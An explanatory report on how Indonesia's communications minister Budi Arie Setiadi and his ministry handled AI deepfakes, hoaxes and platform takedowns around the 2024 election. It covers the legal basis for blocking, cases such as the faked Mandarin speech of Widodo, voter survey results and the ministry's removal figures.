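# Budi Arie Setiadi on AI deepfakes and disinformation in Indonesia's 2024 election

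## The minister and the powers he took over in July 2023

Budi Arie Setiadi was Indonesia's Minister of Communication and Informatics from July 2023 to October 2024, a term that included the general election of 14 February 2024. During the campaign he warned that AI-made voices and images could set voters against each other, and his ministry (Kominfo) labelled false claims and asked social media platforms to remove them. Setiadi started out as a journalist and helped found the business weekly *Kontan* in 1996. In 2013 he founded Projo, a volunteer organisation that worked for Joko Widodo in the presidential elections of 2014 and 2019. After the second victory, Widodo made him a deputy minister for villages and disadvantaged regions. Widodo promoted him to communications minister on 17 July 2023, seven months before the vote. The previous minister, Johnny G. Plate, was by then on trial for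 corruption over a project to build mobile phone towers in remote areas.

Soeriaatmadja (2023), in *Indonesia's Jokowi appoints loyalist to Cabinet in reshuffle ahead of general election*, wrote that many saw the reshuffle as a move to install the president's supporters before the election. Widodo gave a different reason, telling reporters that the phone towers came first and that data sovereignty, artificial intelligence, radio frequencies and satellites also needed finishing (Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, *Press Statement of President of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2023). He mentioned neither hoaxes nor the election. When reporters asked why the post had not gone back to Plate's party, Nasdem, he replied, "To get to work quickly."

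The election was very large. Bakhshi (2024), in *Indonesia's Troubled Democracy*, counted nearly 205 million voters and about 250,000 candidates for some 20,000 posts, from the presidency down to district councils. Widodo had served the two terms the constitution allows and could not stand. Three pairs competed to succeed him:

- Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister, ran with Widodo's eldest son, Gibran Rakabuming Raka. Projo later backed this pair.
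- Ganjar Pranowo, the candidate of Widodo's own party, PDI-P, ran with Mahfud MD, who had been acting communications minister between Plate and Setiadi.
- Anies Baswedan, a former governor of Jakarta and an opposition figure, ran with the party leader Muhaimin Iskandar.

### Hoaxes, deepfakes and the precedent of 2019

A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. To fake a voice, a user gives the software recordings of the person, and it produces new speech or a song in that voice. In April 2023, before Setiadi took office, an AI-generated recording of Widodo singing "Asmalibrasi", a song by the group Soegi Bornean, went viral. According to *Jokowi deepfakes* (Harish, 2023), it fuelled concern about AI-made misinformation before the election. The song did no obvious harm, but someone could just as easily use the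 same method to fake a speech by the president.

The government was worried about false claims before this technology existed. Kominfo calls them *hoaks*, or hoaxes, a term that covers any false or misleading claim, whether or not anyone used AI to make it. Such claims circulated during deadly unrest after the 2019 election. On 21 May 2019 the official count confirmed that Widodo had beaten Prabowo, who alleged massive cheating, and protests broke out in Jakarta. Potkin (2019), in *Indonesia curbs social media, blaming hoaxes for inflaming unrest*, reported six deaths by the next day; The Conversation's *Deepfakes and disinformation swirl ahead of Indonesian election* (2024) gives ten.

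The hoaxes Potkin described were crude. One video, since disproved, purported to show police besieging a mosque, and some versions carried captions claiming that the officers were Chinese people in disguise. A photograph of a riot soldier circulated with the claim that he was a "secret Chinese soldier". Rioters in the city had attacked Chinese-owned businesses in 1998, so a false caption could be dangerous even without AI. But the protesters also had a grievance over the disputed count, so the hoaxes can explain only part of the violence.

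The government responded by limiting the upload of photos and videos on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Twitter. Rudiantara, the minister at the time, explained why in The Jakarta Post's *Jakarta riot government temporarily limits access to social media, messaging apps* (2019). He said people posted false images on open platforms, and others took screenshots that then spread through WhatsApp. Taking down individual posts would be ineffective, he argued, because tens of millions of users were passing the screenshots on. Global Voices' *Indonesia's post-election riots led to free speech violations* (2019) reported that for three days Indonesians could send images and video only through virtual private networks, which route traffic around local restrictions.

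Rudiantara later described the restrictions as the last of three steps. According to *Gov't Takes 3 Steps to Reduce Hoaxes Circulation* (2019), a release from Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, the government first blocks the content or account, then works with the platform to ban accounts, and limits features for everyone only as a last resort. The release also says the ministry banned 551 Facebook accounts, 640 Instagram accounts, 143 YouTube accounts, one LinkedIn account and one website. These total 1,336, compared with the roughly 2,000 accounts and sites in Global Voices' report. The release has no figure for Twitter, which may explain the difference.

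Ross Tapsell, an Indonesia specialist at the Australian National University, told Potkin that slowing photos and video on WhatsApp made sense at a tense moment. But the restrictions also cut off many people who had shared nothing false, and Rudiantara said that removing posts one at a time could not keep up. Setiadi would face the same problem in 2024, when Prabowo was again on the ballot.

### The power to block and the power to order

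Kominfo's authority over online content rests on the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law), the main Indonesian statute in this field. A revision, the Republic of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 19 Tahun 2016* (2016), gave the government an explicit blocking power by adding two paragraphs to Article 40. Paragraph 2a requires the government to prevent the spread of prohibited electronic content. Paragraph 2b lets it cut off access to unlawful material itself or order the operator of a service to do so. Neither paragraph requires a judge's approval, and the revision left the procedure to later regulations.

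The law also carried criminal penalties, but prosecuting an election hoax was much more complicated than removing it. In 2023, the law's offence of spreading false news covered only falsehoods that caused losses to consumers in electronic transactions. To prosecute a lie about a candidate under the ITE Law, the authorities had to use another offence, such as defamation (up to four years in prison) or stirring up ethnic or religious hatred (up to six).

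In The Jakarta Post's *Revised ITE Law could hamper freedom of expression* (2016), Wahyudi Djafar of the Jakarta-based Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy called it dangerous to give the government full authority to block content. After users lost access to the news site Suarapapua.com, Arnoldus Belau, a journalist there, and the Alliance of Independent Journalists took the issue to the Constitutional Court. They wanted the government to issue a written decision before blocking content, but did not ask the judges to abolish the power.

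The court refused on 27 October 2021. According to *The Summary of the Decision of Case Number 81/PUU-XVIII/2020* (2021), from the Constitutional Court of Indonesia, the majority reasoned that unlawful content spreads faster than officials can draft a written decision, and that anyone with a complaint can object, appeal or go to court afterwards. Two judges, Suhartoyo and Saldi Isra, dissented. They would have upheld the power only if the government gave a written or digital explanation before or with the block, so that the people affected would know the grounds.

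Both arguments are stronger during an election. A false clip released on the eve of voting can mislead voters within hours, which supports the majority's view. But a campaign lasts only weeks, and a candidate's supporter gains little from having a wrongly removed post restored after polling day. The dissenters' remedy would hardly have delayed the government, since a digital notice can go out with the order.

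The ministry itself supplied most of the missing procedure in Ministerial Regulation 5 of November 2020, or MR5. It requires private operators of online services, including foreign social media companies with users in Indonesia, to register or face blocking. Article 9 prohibits three classes of content: content that breaks any Indonesian law, content that disturbs the public and disrupts public order, and content that shows people how to reach prohibited material or gives them access to it (Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Informatics, *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika Nomor 5 Tahun 2020*, 2020). Ministries and state agencies decide what falls into the second class.

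A takedown, meaning the removal of a post or of access to it, then goes through these steps:

1. A member of the public, a state body, a law enforcement officer or a court asks for the removal. State bodies, law enforcers and courts must attach an official letter or ruling, a legal analysis, a screenshot and the exact link.
2. The minister sends the platform an order by email or another electronic system.
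3. The platform has 24 hours to comply, or four hours in urgent cases. Urgent cases are terrorism, child pornography, and content that disturbs the public and disrupts public order.
4. A platform for user-generated content that misses the deadline faces a fine. The ministry sends it with a letter of reprimand, and can send up to three such letters, at intervals of 24 hours or four.
5. If the platform misses the deadline or does not pay, the minister can block the entire service or order internet providers to do it.

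Two details of MR5 matter for elections. First, the phrase about disturbing the public appears in both the definition of prohibited content and the list of urgent cases, so once officials decide that a political hoax is disturbing, the four-hour deadline applies without any further test. Second, step five requires the minister to consider a platform's reasons before blocking it if the original request came from the public, but not if it came from a state body.

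### ARTICLE 19's objections and the ministry's reply

ARTICLE 19, a London-based organisation that campaigns for free expression, called on the government to revoke MR5. It objected mainly, in *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020* (2021), that people cannot tell in advance what MR5 forbids. International human rights law requires a restriction on speech to be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. MR5 does not define "public order" and leaves the term to be interpreted by the government, which also issues the orders under the regulation.

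The group's second criticism was that MR5 gives companies an incentive to remove lawful posts. A company with four or 24 hours to act has little time to check whether a post is unlawful. It risks a fine and the loss of its whole Indonesian audience if it leaves up a prohibited post, but only a user's complaint if it removes a lawful one. MR5 also makes platforms responsible for keeping prohibited content off their services in the first place. ARTICLE 19 argued that they can do this only with automated filters, which will also block lawful speech. The regulation doesn't specify the size of the fines. ARTICLE 19 found amounts only in officials' statements in the media, which put them at 100 million to 500 million rupiah per item, then about $6,950 to $34,740.

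ARTICLE 19 did credit MR5 with some safeguards. Platforms must offer a way to report content, respond to the reports, and tell users when someone has complained about their posts. But these duties apply to the companies, and the group objected mainly to the government's role. It wanted courts, not a ministry, to decide what is unlawful.

The ministry said it would use the power sparingly. Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, its director general for informatics applications, told Yuniar, in *Indonesian law targeting 'disturbing' online posts harms free speech, data privacy*, that it would take down only content it deemed "very disturbing and very unsettling". Nenden Arum of SAFEnet, a Southeast Asian digital rights group, had told the same reporter that the authorities could use the rule to silence critics, because nobody knew how they defined disturbing. Pangerapan's reply does not really address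 her concern. His standard is stricter than the one in MR5, but it was an official's promise, and a later minister could drop it without changing the regulation. Setiadi took over that discretion in July 2023.

### Who did what in an election

Kominfo was one of three bodies that helped police online campaigning, and it dealt with the platforms. The General Elections Commission (KPU) runs elections and writes the campaign rules. The General Election Supervisory Agency (Bawaslu) oversees campaigns and handles reported violations.

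The KPU's rules for 2024 allowed each contestant up to 20 campaign accounts on every type of platform, as long as the contestant registered them with the commission first. Such a limit helps Bawaslu monitor official campaigns but does little about a supporter or paid propagandist who posts a fake from an unregistered account. The Jakarta Post's *KPU won't regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies* (2023) reported in June, a month before Setiadi's appointment, that the commission would not regulate the use of AI in campaigns. Bawaslu would therefore have to judge a deepfake by the general rules on slander, hatred and the like.

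Bawaslu had wanted to monitor social media for some time, and in December 2022 Widodo publicly backed its plan for a monitoring team "because the problem often starts with social media" (Tempo, *Jokowi Supports Election Supervisory Board to Establish Social Media Monitoring Program*, 2022). The next day, Bawaslu's chair, Rahmat Bagja, warned that slander and hoaxes could bring criminal charges even outside the campaign because "the ITE Law is tougher than the Election Law," according to the Indonesian news site VOI.

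In August 2023, a few weeks into Setiadi's term, Kominfo and Bawaslu formed a joint task force to monitor campaigning on social media. According to the state news agency ANTARA (2023), Bawaslu would examine suspect content and, if it found a violation, recommend that Kominfo have the post taken down or the account closed. Usman Kansong, a director general at the ministry, said task force members could go directly to representatives of Meta, Twitter and Google, which had all promised support, but he did not name TikTok.

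On paper, this arrangement put a check on the minister, since an agency outside his ministry would decide whether a post broke the campaign rules. But under MR5, Kominfo could still act against content it considered disturbing without a recommendation from Bawaslu. Bawaslu did not always press for restraint either. *Bawaslu and Kominfo Join Forces to Ensure Hoax-free 2024 Election* (Cpiet, 2023) reports that in September, Bawaslu member Herwyn Malonda asked the ministry to act quickly against accounts that could "potentially disturb the elections", which is a looser test than a proven violation.

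Setiadi had wanted to go further. Shortly after his inauguration he told reporters that Indonesia might soon need an agency to monitor "disturbing" content on social media, and compared it to the Indonesian Broadcasting Commission, which oversees television and radio. The comparison is loose, because there are few broadcasters, while Facebook alone had 130 million accounts in Indonesia in 2019, according to Potkin. Rights activists feared that such a body would stifle free expression and could become a tool of mass surveillance (Janti, 2023, *Social media monitoring agency could curb free speech, activists warn*). A week later Setiadi pledged that the monitoring would prevent conflict without suppressing free speech, and would uphold democratic principles. He didn't say who would sit on the body or what it could do, because he said discussions were at an early stage. The agency was still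 only a plan when Indonesians voted. In May 2024, three months after the election, Setiadi revived the idea as a council that would monitor the platforms as well as the posts (Indra, 2024, *Govt revisits plan for social media council*).

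## October to December 2023: the warnings, the Mandarin video and the first measures

### Faces, voices and fights

Speaking in Jakarta on Thursday, 19 October 2023, just under four months before the vote, Setiadi warned about AI and the election. According to ANTARA's Indonesian report, he asked his listeners to imagine that someone had copied their voice and face and used the copy to slander them. He suggested that they would end up in a fight, even though the whole thing was a product of AI. In its English version, ANTARA (2023) quoted him as saying, "You can fight with your friends because of the sophistication of AI."

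Budi Arie said that AI misinformation could influence the electoral process, but both of his examples ended in a quarrel. Preventing conflict was an understandable priority after the deaths of 2019. But officials who focus on conflict will look for posts that might upset people, and true or merely rude posts can do that as well as false ones.

Setiadi agreed that Indonesia needed rules on AI, but said the government was still studying it and would focus on ethics. "We must not change regulations too often," he said, adding that officials first had to understand what AI does. In the meantime, the ministry would fight hoaxes, slander and hate speech through technology, culture and democracy. Studying a new technology before making a law about it was defensible, but it meant that the campaign would probably begin before Indonesia had a law on AI.

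### The president's speech in Mandarin

A week later the ministry was dealing with a deepfake of the president. In an 80-second YouTube video, Widodo appeared to give a speech in fluent Mandarin. According to Rayda (2024), in *Indonesia Elections 2024*, the video came down immediately, but copies "spread like wildfire on messaging services". Rayda wrote that the copies circulated particularly among his critics, who wanted to portray him as pro-China and stir up anti-Chinese feeling among conservatives and nationalists.

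Reports on the video focus on the fact that Widodo appeared to speak Mandarin and mention no scandalous statement. The language alone was enough to reinforce the suspicion of viewers who already thought he was too close to Beijing. The hoaxes about disguised Chinese soldiers had exploited the same suspicion in 2019.

On 26 October the ministry declared the video misleading. Its staff had found the same footage in a recording uploaded on 13 November 2015 by the US-Indonesia Society (USINDO), an American organisation that promotes ties between the two countries. The recording shows Widodo speaking at a gala dinner in Washington, which USINDO's *Dinner in Honor of President Joko Widodo* (2015) dates to 26 October 2015. The ministry published the YouTube address of the original, so anyone could repeat the comparison. The same address appears beside Widodo's remarks in USINDO's *President's Report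 October 2015* (2015).

In its notice, republished by the communications office of Central Java province (Diskominfo Jateng, 2023), the ministry stated as fact that Widodo had not spoken Mandarin and that the video was disinformation, but said only that the editing had allegedly used deepfake technology. Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, the director general who presented the finding, also said "allegedly", according to Lahur (2023), but the headline of that article, *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake*, left the word out.

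Lahur's article says Widodo gave the original speech in Indonesian, while Rayda and others say English. The verdict is the same either way.

The notice listed seven false claims. The ministry linked only the Mandarin video to AI, and most of the others needed none. Two were forged official letters, and another was a rumour that sunglasses cause skin cancer. One video claimed that the anti-corruption commission had arrested Prabowo. Its maker had doctored a picture that also appeared in a 2020 news report, and the narrator read out an opinion article. Another video claimed that Megawati Soekarnoputri, who led Widodo's party, was furious with him, but the footage did not show this.

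The seventh item was a Google Maps label that renamed the Constitutional Court the "Family Court", a joke about nepotism. Earlier that month the court, whose chief justice was Widodo's brother-in-law, had allowed Gibran to run for vice president. The ministry classed the joke as disinformation, alongside the faked speech, although few people can have believed that the court had changed its name. The ministry also noted that Google had removed the label.

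### How someone made the video

Independent fact-checkers at Tempo also rated the video false, and CIMPLE Explorer, a research database of fact-checks, lists it as "not credible" based on that rating. The French news agency AFP called the video "AI-manipulated" without qualification.

Lilik Mardjianto, a journalism lecturer at Universitas Multimedia Nusantara, told The Conversation that some deepfakes, including the Mandarin video, use "factual videos but manipulate the voice using AI". Endang Wahyu Pamungkas, an informatics lecturer, said in Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta's *What is Deepfake?* that the software drew on data from Mandarin speakers and synchronised the result with the president's facial expressions.

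Endang attributed deepfakes to generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks are trained against each other. One produces fakes and the other distinguishes them from real examples, and training continues until the fakes are hard to identify. This helps explain why detection software struggles with deepfakes. Endang described the technique in general and did not report a forensic test of this clip.

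A similar video from the following month better shows the evidence a fake can contain. In it, China's president, Xi Jinping, appeared to speak English in San Francisco. AFP compared it with the genuine footage, in which he spoke Mandarin, and found that the sound did not always match his mouth. Xi had said that China never bets against the United States, but in the fake he said that China "does not read books from the United States". The Mandarin phrases for losing a bet and reading books sound almost the same, so the software had probably mistranscribed his speech and then translated the wrong words. AFP also traced the clip to a satirical account that had labelled it as AI.

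The 2015 recording proves that the Mandarin in the Widodo video was false, and AFP's finding supports the ministry's suspicion that AI was used. The ministry did not name the software or the person who used it, and may have lacked the means to do so. After the election, Usman Kansong, another of the ministry's directors general, told Yuniar A. that there was no specific technology for identifying deepfakes (*Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes*). He said officials had noticed a pattern in which the face was real and the voice similar, but the words did not fit the person.

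Matching a fake to its source avoids the need for a detector, and most people find it easy to understand. But it works only when the forger has altered a public recording that someone can find, so it doesn't work for an invented telephone call, which has no original.

### Setiadi turns to the press

Setiadi discussed the video on 2 November. According to VOI, he called deepfakes an extraordinarily sophisticated kind of hoax and asked journalists to help counter them. He argued that such a video could leave the public with a bad impression without proper handling and press coverage. He wanted reporting to be fast and accurate, and to highlight the benefits of the election to keep the online mood calm.

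The first half of this request is reasonable, since a correction is useless if nobody hears it. The second half is more awkward coming from a minister, because the press also has to report bad news about an election, which may not calm anyone. On the same day, Setiadi said that the ministry's anti-hoax task force was working harder than before, and described its job as explaining to the public which stories were false (VOI).

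### The election desk and its handbook

Setiadi launched an election supervision desk on 28 November, the first day of the official campaign. Pangerapan's directorate general ran it with Bawaslu and the National Police. The ministry and Bawaslu had been cooperating on campaign posts since August, so the main addition was the police, who could open criminal investigations. Setiadi justified the desk by saying the ministry had found more than one new election hoax a day that month.

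VOI's *Types Of Content That Can Be Taken Down By Kominfo*, which draws on a ministry press release, reports that Setiadi said Indonesians were free to speak up online during the election, except for hoaxes, slander and hate speech. VOI's *Entering The Campaign Period, Kominfo Releases The Pocket Book* gives a different version, from the press conference. In that version, Setiadi presented the three exceptions as an instruction from Widodo, and instead of slander he named demeaning other people, for example by calling them animals. This is a much wider ban, because it covers insults, which are common in campaigns and may not make a factual claim that someone can check, as a slanderous accusation does.

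The desk's watch list was longer still. Combining the two reports, it covered:

- hoaxes, slander, defamation and hate speech
- attacks on people's ethnicity, religion, race or social group
- terrorism, radicalism and breaches of information security
- content that disturbed the public or violated social and cultural values
- breaches of civil servants' duty to stay neutral
- negative content that a supervisory agency, such as Bawaslu, recommended for action.

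AI has no entry of its own. Officials would have to treat a deepfake as a hoax, or as slander if it accused someone.

The ministry published a handbook, the 2024 Election Pocket Book, with the desk. It set out the election timetable, the legal basis for acting against content, the rules for campaigning on social media, the categories of prohibited material and how to complain. Setiadi's staff hoped the handbook would help Bawaslu's regional offices report unlawful content. Members of the public could complain to Bawaslu or email the ministry, and could report partisan civil servants through separate government sites.

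What happened next depended on where the content had appeared. Pangerapan described three procedures:

- For a post on social media, the ministry would have it taken down.
- For a news outlet registered with the Press Council, the independent body that handles complaints about journalism, the ministry would consult the council first.
- For an outlet that had not registered, the ministry would freeze it.

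The ministry therefore got an outside opinion only before acting against registered media. This protected established newsrooms from a minister's direct orders, but a small unregistered outlet could lose its site for publishing the same article, and an ordinary user could lose a post without independent review.

Pangerapan listed no procedure for messaging apps, although copies of the Mandarin video had spread on them after the original disappeared from YouTube. Rudiantara had faced the same difficulty with messaging apps in 2019.

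### The AI ethics circular

Setiadi signed his first measure specifically about AI, Circular Letter 9 of 2023, on 19 December and announced it three days later. He addressed it to businesses that develop or run AI and to public and private operators of online services. According to VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, he said foreign platforms operating in Indonesia, such as Meta and Google, should follow it too. He wanted all of them to use it when writing their internal policies on data and AI.

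According to the technology magazine InfoKomputer, the circular sets out nine values: inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, protection of personal data, sustainable development, and intellectual property. Most have little to do with elections. The most relevant is credibility and accountability, which requires that information produced with AI and released to the public be trustworthy, and that someone be able to answer for it.

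Under a further list of responsibilities, companies should prevent racism and other harm to people, manage risks and crises, and provide information about their technology to prevent damage to users or the public. They should also make sure AI does not decide policy on matters that concern humanity. The government, companies and users share the job of watching for misuse.

In early December, the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, cited the Mandarin video as an example of the threat from deepfakes (VOI). At the launch, he said that transparency meant, at a minimum, declaring that a product came from generative AI. Such a declaration would have helped voters directly. But the transparency clause that InfoKomputer printed calls only for openness about the data behind an AI system, and adds that companies "can" tell entitled users how they handle that data. It does not mention labelling videos, so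 a company could follow it closely and still release an unlabelled fake.

Setiadi said the circular was ethical guidance and not legally binding. AI remained subject to existing laws, and for violations he pointed to the ITE Law and the personal data protection law. The authorities could therefore punish a company or user only for breaking existing laws, not for ignoring the circular.

Setiadi promised binding rules, calling the circular a bridge to a more comprehensive law that the ministry was already preparing (VOI, *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*). Because parliament was busy with the election, he planned to wait until the next parliament to put the bill on the legislative programme. The new members took their seats in October 2024, the month Setiadi left the ministry. Bawaslu member Lolly Suhenty was still calling for clear regulation in September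 2026 (Wisesa, 2026, *Pemilu 2029 Rawan Deepfake, Bawaslu Bekali Jajaran Pengawasan AI*).

### What the circular could do about a campaign deepfake

If the Mandarin video had appeared in January 2024, after the circular came out, the company behind the software would have had official encouragement to limit misuse and mark its output. Kansong cited Google, Adobe and Intel as companies that use watermarks to show that an image or video has been digitally altered. A watermark could have let the ministry describe the video without the word "allegedly", but only if the forger had used a tool that adds one, and the circular could not oblige any company to add them.

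If the ministry had ordered the platform hosting the video to remove it, the platform would have had to comply under MR5, which had imposed this duty for three years. Kansong said platforms had 48 hours to comply with such orders, which is longer than MR5 allows, and the circular itself set no deadline.

Setiadi's letter was addressed to companies, so the person who made the video would have had the least to fear from it. The ITE Law's false-news offence would not have applied, because it covers false news that causes losses to consumers, and the Mandarin speech caused none. Prosecutors could have charged the maker with stirring up ethnic hatred, but they would have had to prove that the maker intended to do so. Rayda adds that the election law's ban on attacking opponents applied only if officials could prove a direct link to a campaign team.

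Flattering fakes were even harder to act against. In November, videos appeared of Prabowo and Anies speaking fluent Arabic, which neither can do. Many of their supporters took the videos as proof that the men were learned and had strong Islamic credentials. Because the videos were false, the ministry could call them hoaxes and ask for their removal. But they did not slander anyone, and Titi Anggraeni, an election law expert at the University of Indonesia, told Rayda that the laws were "not yet equipped to deal with them". When Rayda's report came out on 4 February 2024, ten days before the vote, the government was still drafting rules on how ordinary users should use AI.

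## January to March 2024: campaign deepfakes, the platforms and the ministry's figures

### Suharto campaigns for Golkar

On 7 January 2024, just over five weeks before the vote, Golkar's deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted a video in which former president Suharto appeared to ask Indonesians to vote for Golkar, his old party. Suharto ruled for 32 years, until 1998, and died in 2008. Golkar was backing Prabowo, Suharto's former son-in-law. Chen's *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering* reported that the video's makers had cloned Suharto's face and voice, and that it had more than 4.7 million views on X. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* cited an Indonesian news report that Golkar had made the video itself.

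Nobody seems to have labelled the video as AI. Subadi's transcript of the speech in *Etika Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Iklan Politik* (2024) contains no disclaimer, and the paper mentions no label on the posts. But the content makes it obvious that the speech is fake. Suharto says he dreams of modern schools for AI and cybersecurity, and he praises Widodo for continuing his work, although Widodo became president six years after Suharto died. Of 305 comments from Aksa's accounts, Subadi rated 134 as negative, 40 as positive and 131 as neutral. The critics mostly objected to using a dead man in a campaign, so they evidently knew the video was fake.

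The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* classes AI content as deceptive if it falsely shows a candidate saying something, but not if it is parody or if a candidate uses AI transparently. Half of the 78 cases, all from 2024 elections, were not deceptive. By that test, the Suharto video is closer to open campaigning, since a party official posted it under his own name and few viewers can have believed that Suharto was alive. Michigan Public (2024) also treated it as AI content whose origins were not disguised. A label would still have helped, and Nurul Amalia of the Association for Elections and Democracy told BenarNews that her group had proposed a disclaimer on all campaign content made with AI.

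Chen wrote that after several AI videos went viral, the ministry issued advisories warning technology companies and voters to be cautious. Neither Chen nor BenarNews reported that Setiadi or his ministry labelled the Suharto video or asked anyone to remove it.

Other campaigns used AI openly too. Prabowo's team turned him and Gibran into young cartoon characters, while Anies and Ganjar had chatbots for voters. Prabowo's party also ran a more questionable television commercial with AI-generated children, because campaign rules ban real children from appearing. The party's spokesman conceded that some viewers might have thought the children were real.

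### The Paloh recording and Prabowo's Arabic

Later in January, a deceptive video spread with a recording of Surya Paloh, chairman of the Nasdem party, apparently scolding Anies, the candidate he was backing. Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024), in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, wrote that the video's makers supposedly wanted to portray Anies as Paloh's puppet. Anies told a rally that people had to be critical because AI could now generate realistic sound and pictures.

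Unlike the Mandarin video of Widodo, the recording had no public original that officials could compare it with. It is unclear whether Setiadi or the ministry took any action on the recording, as neither Chen nor Muhtadi and Wihardja mention any.

The ministry did act on the video of Prabowo speaking Arabic, labelling it a hoax on 9 November 2023. According to Muhtadi and Wihardja, its makers had used AI on part of a speech that Prabowo gave in Indonesian at the defence ministry. The video was as deceptive as the Paloh recording, but it flattered Prabowo and helped his candidacy, which Setiadi's own organisation supported. There is no record of whether the ministry also asked platforms to remove the video.

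### What voters saw and believed

Muhtadi and Wihardja tested the Paloh and Arabic videos in a survey for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia. Interviewers met a random, nationally representative sample of 2,020 voters in 34 provinces. The first round ran on 17–27 November 2023, before the official campaign, and the second on 2–9 February 2024, days before the vote. Interviewers reached 1,919 people in both rounds. In the second, they played both videos to everyone and asked whether they had come across them before and whether the events had really happened.

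| Video | Had seen or heard it | Believed it | Doubted it | Don't know whether it was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolds Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |

Muhtadi and Wihardja describe this as low exposure and low impact, though 23.2% of some 205 million voters is about 47 million people, a large audience for one faked conversation. More people believed the Arabic video than had seen it before the interview, so at least 9.6% of the sample must have believed it on first viewing. The belief figures therefore show how convincing the videos were to people who watched them, not how many voters they fooled during the campaign.

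In the survey's first round, respondents also rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each pair. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to respondents' answers in February about seeing and believing the videos, controlling for age, gender, income, education and religion. Because the ratings came first, the February answers could not have caused them.

Anies's supporters were less likely to believe that Paloh had scolded him, a result significant at the usual 95% level. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar were also less likely to believe that Prabowo spoke Arabic, but that result was significant only at the 85% level. Prabowo's supporters were neither more nor less likely to believe it. When the researchers used the February ratings instead, Prabowo's supporters were more likely to believe it, but by then the videos could have influenced the ratings.

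Partisanship had a stronger effect on belief in claims made without AI, such as the claim that nepotism influenced the court ruling that let Gibran run. Anies's supporters were more likely to believe this claim, and Prabowo's were less likely to. Overall, 48% of respondents had heard it, twice as many as had come across either deepfake, and 31% believed it.

These results give some support to Setiadi's warning about AI setting people against each other, since voters judged the fakes partly by whom they favoured. But voters judged ordinary rumours the same way, and the survey didn't measure whether either video changed anyone's vote or started an argument.

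### How the ministry worked with the platforms

The platforms removed posts under their own rules, without waiting for an order. The ministry used an automated crawler called AIS to search for what was left, and asked the companies to take down what it found.

In January 2024 Setiadi described two ways of dealing with a hoax (Antara, *Dua langkah Kemenkominfo tangani hoaks Pemilu 2024 di ruang digital*, 2024). The first was to check the claim, stamp it "hoax" and publish the correction on the ministry's website and social media accounts. The ministry did this with a rumour that three identity cards supposedly belonging to Chinese citizens would be used to vote. The second was to have the platform cut off access to the post. Because the corrections appeared on the ministry's own channels, someone who saw the original post might never see them.

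In November 2023, Setiadi told Antara that Meta, Google and TikTok had all "collaborated and communicated well with us". But while the ministry had cut off access to 274 of the 312 items it had found on Facebook since 17 July (88%), it had done so for only 10 of 17 on YouTube and 4 of 21 on TikTok. Facebook had improved its standing since May 2019, when the minister at the time called it the least obedient platform, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Facebook Least Obedient in Meeting Gov't Requests to Block Hoaxes* (2019).

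By 31 January, two weeks before the vote, Setiadi was calling on Meta, TikTok, X, YouTube, Google, the public broadcasters and the state news agency to do more to promote a peaceful election. He also asked social media platforms to be "more serious, responsive, and faster" in acting against hoaxes, hate speech and other illegal election content (Antara, 2024). Antara's report does not mention AI or deepfakes. On 30 January, Google (2024) published a post about teaching Indonesians to detect misinformation, tagged with the names of the ministry, Bawaslu and the KPU.

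In early October 2024, before the regional elections of 27 November, Setiadi also read out a declaration for peaceful elections with the KPU's chairman and a member of Bawaslu, and called on digital platforms to keep the campaign calm. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Minister Calls on Digital Platform to Keep Digital Space Conducive* (2024) records the event.

### The running totals

Setiadi published new totals every few weeks. The ministry counted both "issues", which are individual false claims, and "content items", which are individual posts that carry those claims. VOI's *Facebook Becomes Social Media With The Most Hoax Issues* (2023) reports the October figures, and Antara (2024) reports those for early January. The final totals come from a news conference on 19 March, which Antara (2024) and BenarNews' *Tech giants removed 12M posts spreading disinformation on Indonesian election* covered.

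| Period | Found | Removed | Share of items removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to 26 October 2023 | 101 issues, 526 items | 378 | 72% | VOI |
| 17 July to 26 November 2023 | 96 issues, 355 items | 290 | 82% | Antara |
| December 2022 to 2 January 2024 | 203 issues, 2,882 items | 1,399 | 49% | Antara |
| 17 July 2023 to 6 January 2024 | 160 issues, 2,623 items | 1,236 | 47% | Antara |
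| 1 July 2023 to 27 January 2024 | 2,852 items | not given | – | Antara |
| 17 July 2023 to 18 March 2024 | 3,235 "hoaxes" | 1,971 (BenarNews: 1,923) | 61% (59%) | Antara, BenarNews |

The October total is uncertain. The 101 issues include ten from 2022, which is outside the stated period. Rahayu (2023) reported 98 for 2023 from the same briefing in *Communication Ministry Says Election-Related Hoaxes Increase Tenfold This Year*, but the article's monthly figures add up to 91. When Setiadi gave a number of "hoaxes" in March, he didn't specify whether he meant issues or content items. His figure only makes sense as content items, because the ministry had found about 200 issues by January.

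These totals do not form a trend, because the start dates keep changing. The number of items fell from 526 in October to 355 in November only because the later count left out the first half of 2023. In January, the total fell from 2,882 to 2,852 for the same reason. The Jakarta Post's *Hoaxes and AI* (2023) uses another unit, reports. It gives 772 reports of election hoaxes for the first eight months of 2023, while the ministry's monthly figures for the same period add up to 57 issues.

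Across the three counts that start on 17 July, the number of issues rose by two thirds between 26 November and 6 January, but the number of items rose more than sevenfold. Much of the growth was on X, where the ministry had found 11 items by late October and 947 by 2 January. The campaign began in this period, so people may well have shared more hoaxes. But the ministry may also have started to search X more thoroughly, and it did not publish its method.

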